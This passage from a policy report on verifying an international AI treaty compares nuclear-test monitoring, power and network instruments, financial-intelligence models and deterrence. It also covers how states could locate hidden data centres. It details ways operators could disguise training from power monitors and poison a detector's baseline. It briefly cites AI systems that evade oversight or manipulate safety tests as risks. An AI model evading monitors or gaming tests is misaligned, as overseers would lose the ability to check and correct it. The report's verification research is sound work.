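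Proving that an explosion was nuclear took much longer. Seismic waves can be used to distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but a large chemical explosion makes waves similar to those of a nuclear one. Confirmation depends on radioactive gas, usually xenon, escaping from the underground cavity and drifting to a station. In 2013 this took about 55 days. The gas does not always escape, as Defense One's *North Korea Is Testing Not Just Bombs, But the Entire Global Nuclear* (2017) explains. Even after the 2017 explosion, by far the largest of the six, CTBTO (2017) said it could classify the event as nuclear only once a station had detected airborne radioactivity.

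Secret collection was faster than the open network in 2006, even though the network worked well. The US Director of National Intelligence confirmed North Korea's nuclear explosion one week after the test, while the network's xenon result took two weeks. North Korea also announced its tests, so the network has never been needed to persuade governments that a test happened when the tester denied it. Very small explosions are also still hard to detect. On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026).

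The network detected North Korea's nuclear tests from outside the country because the shock from an explosion crosses borders. A training run emits very little that a distant station could record. A data centre training a model uses power and gives off heat much like any other data centre, and the traffic between its chips can stay inside the building. The instruments for an AI treaty would therefore have to be installed in the suspect's data centre, with the suspect's consent. An operator could disconnect them, although a loss of readings would itself be a warning.

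An explosion is also over in a moment, whereas a training run breaks a FLOP limit through operations that accumulate over days or months, so monitors would have to account for nearly everything a site computed during that time. And readings from an AI site may contain valuable secrets, while seismic records contain few.

### What instruments can measure at a declared site

The simplest instrument is a meter on the cable that supplies a site's electricity. Heat sensors give much the same information, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so they mainly serve as a check on the meter. The total power draw shows how busy the chips are, and its pattern over time can show what they are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and the site's power draw rises and falls with this cycle.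 Chips that answer users' requests don't follow a shared cycle.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this beat even when it speeds up or slows down. In five-minute recordings from a meter that took two readings a second, the program caught at least 96 percent of training runs whose operators made no attempt to hide them, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate a site would set off about three false alarms a day, so monitors would have to judge periods longer than five minutes.

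The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding training. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per training step defeated the program, hiding up to 73 percent of the five-minute recordings. Over a whole day, however, the program still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with one false alarm per thousand. In small-scale tests, this disguise also increased the computation needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 percent. All the power data were simulated, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on the meter of a real data centre, where other machines with a similar cycle could trigger false alarms.

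A sensor close to the chip picks up more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a clamp-on probe to record the current supplied to one Nvidia H200 chip for 23.4 hours. A program learned the patterns of permitted work, which was answering requests and idling, and flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second recordings that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. In a separate test on continuous recordings, it found all 188 episodes of training inserted between permitted tasks, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

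The weak point is the recording the program learns from. If inspectors forget to record the chip standing idle, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip is idle, so they will notice the mistake. But an operator who secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording can make the program miss some training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson added 18 five-second stretches of training to the 340 recordings that set the alarm's threshold, and the program then missed one kind of disguised training completely. It still caught undisguised training, so inspectors who tested the alarm with an ordinary training job would have concluded that it worked. Inspectors could make the recording on their own chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest, but it would have to match the operator's chips closely.

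Network traffic is another source of evidence. During training, chips must keep sending one another large volumes of intermediate results, whereas answering requests takes far less communication between groups of chips. Monitors could look for this difference, or they could limit the connections between chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The site could still serve its users, but its chips could not efficiently work together on one large training run. To check this arrangement, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the operator's code.

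*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A device calculates a hash of all the data that passes through, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data but does not reveal its contents. The monitor keeps the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later the monitor picks some hashes at random, and the operator must deliver the matching data to a secure facility for checking. If the operator has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing it. Optical splitters let the operator see every signal that the monitor receives.

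The design makes it hard to send the results of a secret job out through the cables. Its inventors acknowledge that it does not stop the job from running, and that someone could carry a model out on a disk unless guards searched everyone who left. It is also only a specification, though Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

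Records made by the chips themselves would be the most complete. A security feature called secure boot lets a chip run only approved system software. That software could sign a certificate for each job, recording which code and data produced which model. But the evidence would come from equipment that the suspect possesses and that a rival country may have designed. Baker and colleagues note that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's comparable security technologies in 2024. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s would cost about $120 billion.

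Finally, monitors can rerun a sample of the work. The operator saves copies of a model at intervals during training and declares the code and data it used between them. Monitors choose a few intervals at random, repeat the calculation on chips they trust, and check whether they get nearly the same model. A match is good evidence that the declared work took place, but it does not show that the chips did nothing else. Operators may also find ways to fake a match, so monitors would need further tests for forged records.

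For that, monitors have to compare the declared work with the site's total energy use. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the chip's voltage and even the numbers it multiplies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, derived a limit on what an operator could hide:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + uncertainty about other energy use] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

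An operator could hide work by doing the declared work with as little power as possible, claiming that it used more, and using the difference for hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. On Nvidia A100 chips, the worst case for hidden work was 1.16 times the machine's capacity for declared work, so a power total alone might rule out very little. One schedule that the researchers constructed hid at least 41 percent of capacity. When monitors could rerun the declared work under the same operating conditions, and the operator accepted further restrictions, the worst case fell to 5.9 percent.

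Whether 5.9 percent is good enough depends on the treaty's threshold. If the figure also held for H100s, a declared site with 10,000 of them could secretly reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit Scher and colleagues propose, in about 20 days. Reaching the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* would take more than 50 years. The instruments tested so far suit a high threshold much better than a low one.

### Reporting a verdict without the data

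Sending raw readings to every member, as the test ban's data centre does, would reveal a lot. Kimpson and colleagues cite experiments in which outsiders worked out the design of an AI model from a chip's magnetic field. Rerunning a job is even more intrusive because it requires the model, code and training data, which are a developer's most valuable property and may include military secrets.

Harack and colleagues would solve this with a mutually verified data centre, a facility that both the inspecting and the inspected side have examined and trust. Baker and colleagues describe a small version in which the two sides split control. The inspecting side supplies, guards and runs the computers, so the operator cannot rig them. The operator's side controls the room, blocking radio signals, searching people as they leave and limiting what goes out by cable. Both sides read the checking program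 in advance. The operator then brings in its declared model, code and data. The program reruns random parts of the job, adds up the computation and compares the total with the treaty's limit. Only the answer, "complies" or "does not comply", leaves the building.

A yes-or-no answer contains one bit of information. A thousand of them contain 125 bytes, while a large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, so an inspector could not steal a model this way even with cleverly chosen questions. However, an operator who knows the tests in advance can prepare a model to pass them, and if the tests are secret, the operator has to worry about what they are designed to find out. The program can help by restricting what any test may do, for example by letting it run the model but not read its contents.

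The UK AI Security Institute set a modest precedent when it tested a model confidentially in a pilot with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. The pilot used security features in existing chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that these features are probably not secure against every state. *INTCC* (2026), a design for commercial data processing, would provide more than a verdict, because its software records every operation and proves that the whole record followed an agreed policy, without revealing the sequence of operations. It too relies on a secure area inside the processor.

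A sealed facility that reports only "does not comply" gives other members nothing to analyse, whereas under the test ban any member can analyse the signal from a seismic station and form its own view. An accused state can answer that the facility is faulty or rigged. The facility's verdict also replaces a judgement that the test ban reserves for governments. The treaty could instead have the checking program report a narrower fact, such as whether the declared computation matches the energy used, and leave members to decide whether that amounts to a violation. Countries that did not help to build the facility would also want to inspect it and read its program, because they would otherwise have to rely on the word of the two powers that did.

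### Hidden sites and unready hardware

If meters at declared sites worked perfectly, violations would move to hidden sites. Baker and colleagues accept that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, since a cheating government will choose the method least likely to expose it.

Their answer is to have monitors check the location and owner of a random sample of AI chips, from manufacture to destruction, so that anyone equipping a large hidden site would leave a gap in the records. Scher and Thiergart also expect this to be more reliable than searching for secret buildings with satellites or electricity records. But tracking works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Chips already smuggled would be missing from the records from the start, and finding them would probably take intelligence work. Advocates of instruments can fairly reply that the test ban kept national technical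 means for similar reasons, and that spies would have less to look for if meters covered the known sites.

Small sites are harder to monitor. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activities that use thousands of advanced chips over several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would reach about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the limit that Scher and colleagues want. Harack and colleagues assume that developers will be able to spread a training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, the instruments would have to cover those data centres too.

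Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart similarly found in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. The UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted experts about building checks into AI hardware. The most optimistic thought that tens of millions of dollars and two years would bring such hardware to production at scale, and the most pessimistic thought it impossible.

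Human inspectors could begin at once, counting chips, installing cameras and checking cables while engineers developed other methods. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. In its notes to the book treaty, on the If Anyone Builds It website, MIRI warns that chip owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring. Until the technology matures, a site would therefore need monitors in the building continuously or would have to switch its chips off. MIRI would allow lighter checks at military and intelligence data centres, where governments would most resist foreign inspectors and where a state could most easily hide a forbidden project.

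## The case for leaving intelligence with national authorities

Monitoring instruments need the host country's permission, and many also need years of engineering. Governments already have intelligence services, police and regulators that could look for violations without sharing their findings with a central agency. National offices could exchange information directly, as the offices that fight money laundering do. Or each state could rely on its own spies and threaten to sabotage any AI project that alarmed it. The November agreement already has the United States and China check each other independently, but it also sends members' reports through a treaty body.

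### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, used to chair Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (September 2026), she assumes that the United States and China will not soon agree on privacy, censorship or military uses of AI. She thinks they could still agree on preventing catastrophes, because neither would gain from losing control of an AI system that could copy itself, evade oversight or help someone make a biological weapon.

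Under Wagman's pact, governments would agree on a list of warning signs. When these appeared, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before a dangerous ability existed, but there would be no permanent limit on the speed of AI development. The signs could include fast growth in the research that AI does on its own, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, and unusual increases in chip use. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that a government acting in its own interest would comply.

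Some of these signs would be much easier for outsiders to notice than others. A company that doubles its number of chips has to buy or rent the extra ones from somebody, but perhaps only its own staff know how much of its research runs without people. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies. Wagman thinks these evaluators could supply part of the evidence, but they would not tell Washington whether Beijing was complying, or tell Beijing whether Washington was.

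In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (May 2026), Wagman explains why she prefers finance to nuclear arms control as a model. Governments build nuclear weapons at identifiable facilities, whereas private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure worldwide. Like AI companies, banks compete across borders and carry risks that no single bank can contain. Governments responded with common standards, duties for states and companies, expert reviews and penalties, without waiting decades to ratify a treaty. Wagman would have panels of public and private experts judge companies and states against agreed criteria. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, and the others would face rising costs.

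### How governments review one another

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It writes standards for governments, such as making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers and running a financial intelligence unit. It does not investigate individual launderers.

Experts from several member countries then examine another member's laws and how well they work in practice. Under the rules described in FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, the country under review must prove to the others that its system is effective. Reviews take place roughly every six years, according to FACT Coalition's *FACT Sheets*.

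FATF can put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and the worst cases on a blacklist. According to the Basel Institute on Governance, grey-listing is usually predictable because it depends mainly on a country's evaluation ratings. A country risks listing if it gets poor ratings for technical compliance on 15 or more of the 40 standards. FATF cannot fine anyone, but big banks, which the FACT Coalition calls "unofficial market enforcers", adjust their dealings with a country according to FATF's findings, so a listing can cost that country investment.

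Members decide by consensus in private, according to RUSI's *Opening the Door*, although Britain is opening its 2027 evaluation to researchers. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point out that poorer countries may struggle to pay for complex controls. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Greylisted and Red Flags* raises the question of whether the lists are fair to these countries, since more of the Global South is coming under scrutiny.

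An AI version could review whether each member made cloud providers identify their customers and whether its authorities answered foreign requests. Reviewers would need laws, statistics and interviews, but hardly any secret information. Chip sellers and cloud companies could treat customers in a listed country as risky, as banks do. That would hurt a country that imports its chips, but it would be a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, or against China, which already faces American export controls.

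### How financial intelligence units exchange reports

Individual cases go through the Egmont Group, a network of financial intelligence units. It has 186 members, according to Money Laundering Bulletin's *Egmont Group looks ahead to more systematic information exchange*. Each unit keeps the reports it receives from its own banks and sends extracts abroad over a secure network.

The Egmont Group's *Principles for Information Exchange Between Financial Intelligence Units* (2025) are binding on members. A unit that wants information must describe the case, give its reason for asking and explain how the case is linked to the country it is asking. In a brochure, the Egmont Group (2025) tells units to avoid "fishing expeditions". The receiving unit should be able to make the same searches as it would for a domestic case, and the rules encourage it to send at least an interim answer within 30 business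 days. It may refuse if the other unit cannot protect the information or has itself repeatedly failed to cooperate, but not because of bank secrecy.

The recipient may use the answer only for the agreed purpose, and needs the supplier's permission to pass it on or use it in court. This is a milder form of the originator control that intelligence services use. A supplier that refuses permission must explain why. The recipient may assume consent if the request named the police force or prosecutor who would see the answer and the supplier did not explicitly object.

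Egmont Group's *Annual Report 2024–2025* (2026) gives totals from the 139 units that answered its survey.

| Information handled in 2024 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Reports of suspicious transactions or activity received | 22,601,956 |
| Reports of transactions above a fixed amount | 852,208,870 |
| Requests sent to foreign units | 22,625 |
| Disclosures sent abroad without a request | 106,736 |

The units sent one foreign request for every thousand reports of suspicious activity, though a single request can cover more than 50 people or companies. They volunteered information almost five times as often as they asked for it. Volunteering information would matter for AI too, because an office cannot ask about a project it does not know about.

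### What an AI office would receive and send

An AI office on this model would receive reports from companies in its own country. Cloud providers could report customers who rented more than a set number of chips, or whose use looked like training although they had declared another purpose. Chip sellers could report large orders from buyers with no obvious need for them, and banks could report payments to suspected front companies.

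AI developers already have some reporting duties. California's SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents, including theft of a model's weights and loss of control, and New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of about 72 hours, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*. China also requires rapid reports of serious incidents. An AI office could collect these reports from the start, but it would still need reports from cloud providers and chip sellers to find a developer who was hiding something.

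Suppose a company in Brazil rents 500 H100s from each of four cloud providers in Ireland, Japan, Norway and Canada. Each provider sees only a medium-sized customer. Brazil's office notices the payments and asks the other four offices who controls the accounts, how many chips each account uses and when that use began. Those offices could answer from billing records without sending any of the customer's code or data. If the answers showed that all four accounts had the same owner, Brazil could open an investigation at home, and the other countries could ask their providers to suspend the service.

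The financial timetable of 30 business days, or six weeks, would be too slow for this. 2,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days if the customer could make the four groups of chips work together efficiently. Offices would need an urgent channel and the power to stop a job while they investigated. That power has a precedent, since 97 of the 139 financial units in the survey can postpone or suspend a transaction.

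The comparison with finance is much weaker when a government is the violator. A financial intelligence unit looks for private criminals, whom its government usually wants to catch. If Brazil's government were secretly paying for the training run, Brazil's office would not send the requests, and it could answer any foreign inquiry by saying it had found nothing. Peer reviewers might eventually notice that the office was not independent, but reviews are six years apart, so they would probably notice too late.

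### The financial system's record

Wagman says the financial system "did change behaviour at scale", though she calls it far from perfect. More than 120 countries have adopted the cryptocurrency rules she helped to write, so the system is good at spreading rules, but the evidence that it catches criminals is much weaker. AIR's *Financial Crime* estimates that less than 1 percent of financial crime is detected, despite hundreds of billions of dollars spent on compliance. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could help fight financial crime by reinventing integrity* (2026) cites a UN estimate that the amount laundered equals 2 to 5 percent of the world's economic output. All such figures are rough because undetected crimes can't be counted.

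FATF's own reviews also show a gap between rules and results. *G7 France*, a publication for the 2026 Évian summit, reports that a 2025 assessment found major structural deficiencies in how 69 percent of the jurisdictions reviewed investigate, prosecute and convict people for terrorist financing. El Khoury (2025) describes how American agents traced thousands of cryptocurrency wallets that scammers had used against more than 400 victims. El Khoury calls the case a rare victory because jurisdictional limits, slow procedures and old computer systems usually hold the authorities back.

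AI offices might do better because they would have fewer customers to check. Millions of people make odd-looking bank transfers, but very few rent the 100,000 H100s that a run at the limit in *A Narrow Path* might take. If the limit were 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundred chips would be enough to reach it, and the offices would have to find violators among far more ordinary businesses.

On the other hand, treaty members would need to catch nearly every violator if MIRI is right about the danger of a single superintelligence. Police, by contrast, make crime riskier and less profitable even when they intercept only a small share of laundered money.

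### Spying backed by threats

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how states might restrain one another without a treaty. They argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence could dominate every other state, so its rivals would disable the project before it succeeded. A state that expected such an attack would have less reason to try. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War.

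In the strategy Hendrycks and colleagues describe, each government would first spy on its rivals' AI projects. If it found one that threatened its security, it could sabotage the work covertly, for instance by tampering with a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. Each step would give the rival a chance to back down. The threat of attack would also give the government leverage to demand inspections, so it would not have to rely on spies alone. Governments would also keep records of AI chips to stop terrorists and other rogue groups from getting them.

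*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats this standoff as a possible default, because states that can easily sabotage their rivals may do so without first reaching an agreement. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that sabotage is feasible now, because leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, and because security at most AI companies is lax.

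### Whether spies could see enough

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are poor measures of how close a rival is to superintelligence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost considerably less to develop than leading American models, partly thanks to better algorithms. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. American intelligence services could have missed the change in algorithms even if they had counted every chip in China.

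Arnold also expects progress to come in bursts that leave little time to respond, and work to be spread over many laboratories, which stretches any intelligence service. A false alarm or a missed advance could be disastrous. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence and recommend an attack. Or they might miss a new design and do nothing. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also doubts that great powers would recognise the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

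Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. Governments would spy on and misread each other with or without a doctrine of deterrence, and a known sequence of smaller steps gives them an alternative to a sudden large attack. This is a good argument for MAIM over an unrestrained race, but it does not improve the spies' information, so a government that wants to know whether others are obeying a ban still has the problem Arnold describes.

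They also propose verifying the location of chips and using AI to help inspect data centres, and expect states to accept these measures once deterrence gives them a reason. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) finds this argument circular. A state can threaten to attack a project only if it can tell that the project has gone too far. It may need inspections to tell, but it is supposed to obtain those inspections by making the threat. MIRI suggests that states could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, though it calls this blackmail and expects resistance.

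Mutual spying also requires each side to leave its AI companies fairly easy to penetrate. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation. But a spy who can read a laboratory's plans may be able to steal its models too, so governments have a strong reason to keep spies out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) urges the United States to threaten sanctions and other consequences against states that steal model weights or attack AI infrastructure. If that policy worked, other states would learn less about American AI, and the deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would weaken.

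### Where to draw the line

A threat works best if the other side knows what will trigger it. Hendrycks has suggested a line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which he calls an intelligence recursion. MIRI considers this far too late, since a project could be very close to superintelligence by then. A developer could also approach the line gradually, automating a little more of its research each month, so that no single month would justify an attack. And developers cannot reliably predict what their own next model will be able to do, so a foreign government has little hope of predicting it.

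Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, in most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never defined "sufficiently", yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. If states misunderstood each other about AI, early, limited sabotage would show that one of them had gone too far.

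The cyberattack example offers limited support because a government knows within minutes that its power grid has failed, but it might not learn for months that a rival has automated its research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that the threat has no effect on leaders who have not heard of it or do not believe it. It also predicts that such deterrence will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms will keep changing what a dangerous project looks like.

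Sabotage may also fail to stop a determined state. MIRI cites Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges and probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. Critics at RAND, an American research institute, argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state that continued would have to spend heavily on defence, which would slow it down.

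In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney estimates the probability of each step in the argument for the case in which the United States leads. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would attack American AI projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The combined probability is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how several fairly likely steps can lead to an unlikely result. Delaney adds that even a successful standoff would need good verification to last, since each side would otherwise be tempted to break out first.

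MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which spies could detect more easily. A treaty limit on chips or FLOP would draw a similar line, so deterrence may work better as a way to enforce a ban than as a substitute for one.

Some researchers at RAND want to reduce the need for threats. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A government that expected to withstand a rival's lead would have less reason to attack because of an uncertain report.

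### Sharing only with allies

Governments could also share intelligence only with countries they already trust. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have exchanged intercepted communications for decades under the Five Eyes arrangement. They have common rules for protecting sources and could start sharing intelligence on AI projects without negotiating a treaty.

A wider group of governments is forming to protect AI technology. In November 2026, Israel and other founding members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative, signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting AI infrastructure and sensitive technology (Israel National News, *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*, 2026). Nine governments agreed to identify and safeguard AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks from China, according to EconoTimes' *United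 States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). Officials who trace diverted chips for this purpose would also find some bound for hidden sites.

The declaration aims to protect the members' technology from China, though, and does not limit what they may build. A treaty that relied on such a group would have good information about China but little independent information about the United States. China could reasonably regard it as a hostile alliance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in a dialogue about the AI summits of mid-2026 discussed China's ambition to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If China built them, two groups of states could each end up gathering evidence about the other.

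Direct contact between the two powers would help with this, but it is at an early stage. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reports that in September 2026 the two countries proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. American officials also suggested that AI companies in both countries "police themselves" and share information, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the next phase of talks cannot produce even a joint definition of red lines for AI-enabled cyberattacks and similar dangers.

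### Two accounts of one building

Leaving intelligence with national authorities protects sources better than giving it to a central agency, because fewer governments see each report. A government can also act on its own intelligence at once. This speed advantage is much smaller when the evidence is in another country, because a foreign office may take weeks to reply.

Countries with small intelligence services would see little beyond what more powerful allies chose to share. Direct exchange between offices would help them only partly. Egmont's rules let a unit refuse to share with a partner that does not reciprocate, and a country with no cloud industry would have few records to offer.

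If intelligence stayed with national authorities, nobody would have the job of settling disputes about what had happened. Suppose the United States announces that a data centre in western China is training a forbidden model, and China replies that the building runs a chatbot. Each government shows its allies some of its evidence and keeps the rest secret. Other countries would probably believe the side they already supported, and they might set up rival monitoring groups, much as eleven governments began monitoring sanctions on North Korea after Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that had done so. A peer review like FATF's could establish whether China's AI office had adequate powers and staff, but not what the chips in the building were doing.

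## Can members find a state's hidden data centre?

Before governments can argue about what a data centre's chips are doing, one of them has to find the data centre. Foreign analysts can do this in several ways without the host state's help, but each method misses some kinds of site.

The size of a hidden data centre matters most to whether members can find it. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find and that those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. They are unsure about 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Their proposed treaty would cover every cluster above 16 H100s, including some in this most difficult range.

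### Satellite images

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, says in its *Methodology* that three features together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Satellite images cannot show the chips themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings that look like their neighbours.

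Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit lower, at about 10 megawatts or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that this estimate rests on a single analysis, which used a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer to classify satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence, since a program that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that open research does not show.

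Cooling equipment gives a physical reason to expect a detection limit somewhere in this range. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd beside a building of only about 2,000 square metres. Just 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning.

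The detection limit also depends more on megawatts than on the number of chips, so a state could hide more computing capacity as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100-equivalents, with 824 megawatts of electrical power for computing. At that ratio, 10 megawatts would supply about 12,000 H100-equivalents.

Finding a data centre in a country is harder than recognising one in a picture. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but they seem to have combined figures from two dates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave the 15 percent figure for 13 American sites in November 2025, when the world total was roughly 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips at those sites would make up about 12 percent of 20.2 million.

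Epoch AI has since found many more sites. By 16 September 2026 its database covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of global AI computing capacity, according to its *AI data centers*. On 3 December it put the share at 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

Epoch AI has not located the remaining half partly because it gives priority to the largest sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and began with the United States. The half it has located doesn't show that anyone could find a secret site, because the search usually starts from company announcements, news reports or social media. For example, *The New York Times* alerted the researchers to Amazon data centres in Mississippi. They knew that some were in Madison County, so they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the new buildings with an Amazon site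 in Indiana. To find a secret project, they would need an informant or an intercepted message to give them a similar starting point.

Without a lead on the location, members would have to search an enormous area. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial satellite images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Even at the lowest price, imaging all of China once would cost about $140 million. Free images are less detailed, but they are taken often and show when somebody clears land for a large building.

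Some sites would escape even a thorough search. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of chips but has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Heat-sensing satellites may help, since a data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day, but Scher and Thiergart warn that satellites are unlikely to distinguish an AI data centre from any other kind.

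### Power use

A site that draws 10 megawatts around the clock stands out in a utility's records, but so do many legitimate sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that size. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, and smelters, paper mills and large hospitals also use a lot of power day and night. At 100 kilowatts, or 100 H100-equivalents, Koopmanschap and Barten see nothing in a site's power use that would reveal it.

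Parshall (2026) is more optimistic about detecting small sites in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households. They draw it constantly, while most businesses use far less at night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only 6 had an average load above 90 percent of their peak in a typical month. About 943,000 American commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts. If the same share of these had such steady use, inspectors would need to look more closely at about 7,000 buildings.

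Electricity companies have found loads of this size before. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year at around 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site used 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering each part of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

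Meters cannot single out a small cluster whose consumption disappears into that of a much larger customer. Inspectors would then have to visit possible hosts at random. If there are N possible hosts and k of them contain a cluster, the number of visits that gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one is roughly

visits ≈ N × (1 − 0.05^(1/k))

Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites could hide a 16-chip cluster, and that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 130 such clusters to finish within two years. The formula gives about 5,400 visits, or 2,700 a year. The US workplace safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so a government could manage this at home, but foreign inspectors limited to 20 visits a year could not. Splitting a project into more clusters means each one could be hidden at more sites, but inspectors would also have more clusters to find.

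Foreign inspectors would have a better chance of finding a single large site. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in two years would take about 20,000 H100s drawing 32 megawatts, and Parshall finds only around fifty industrial sites in the United States large enough to hide that power draw. Inspectors making 20 visits a year could see all of them in two and a half years.

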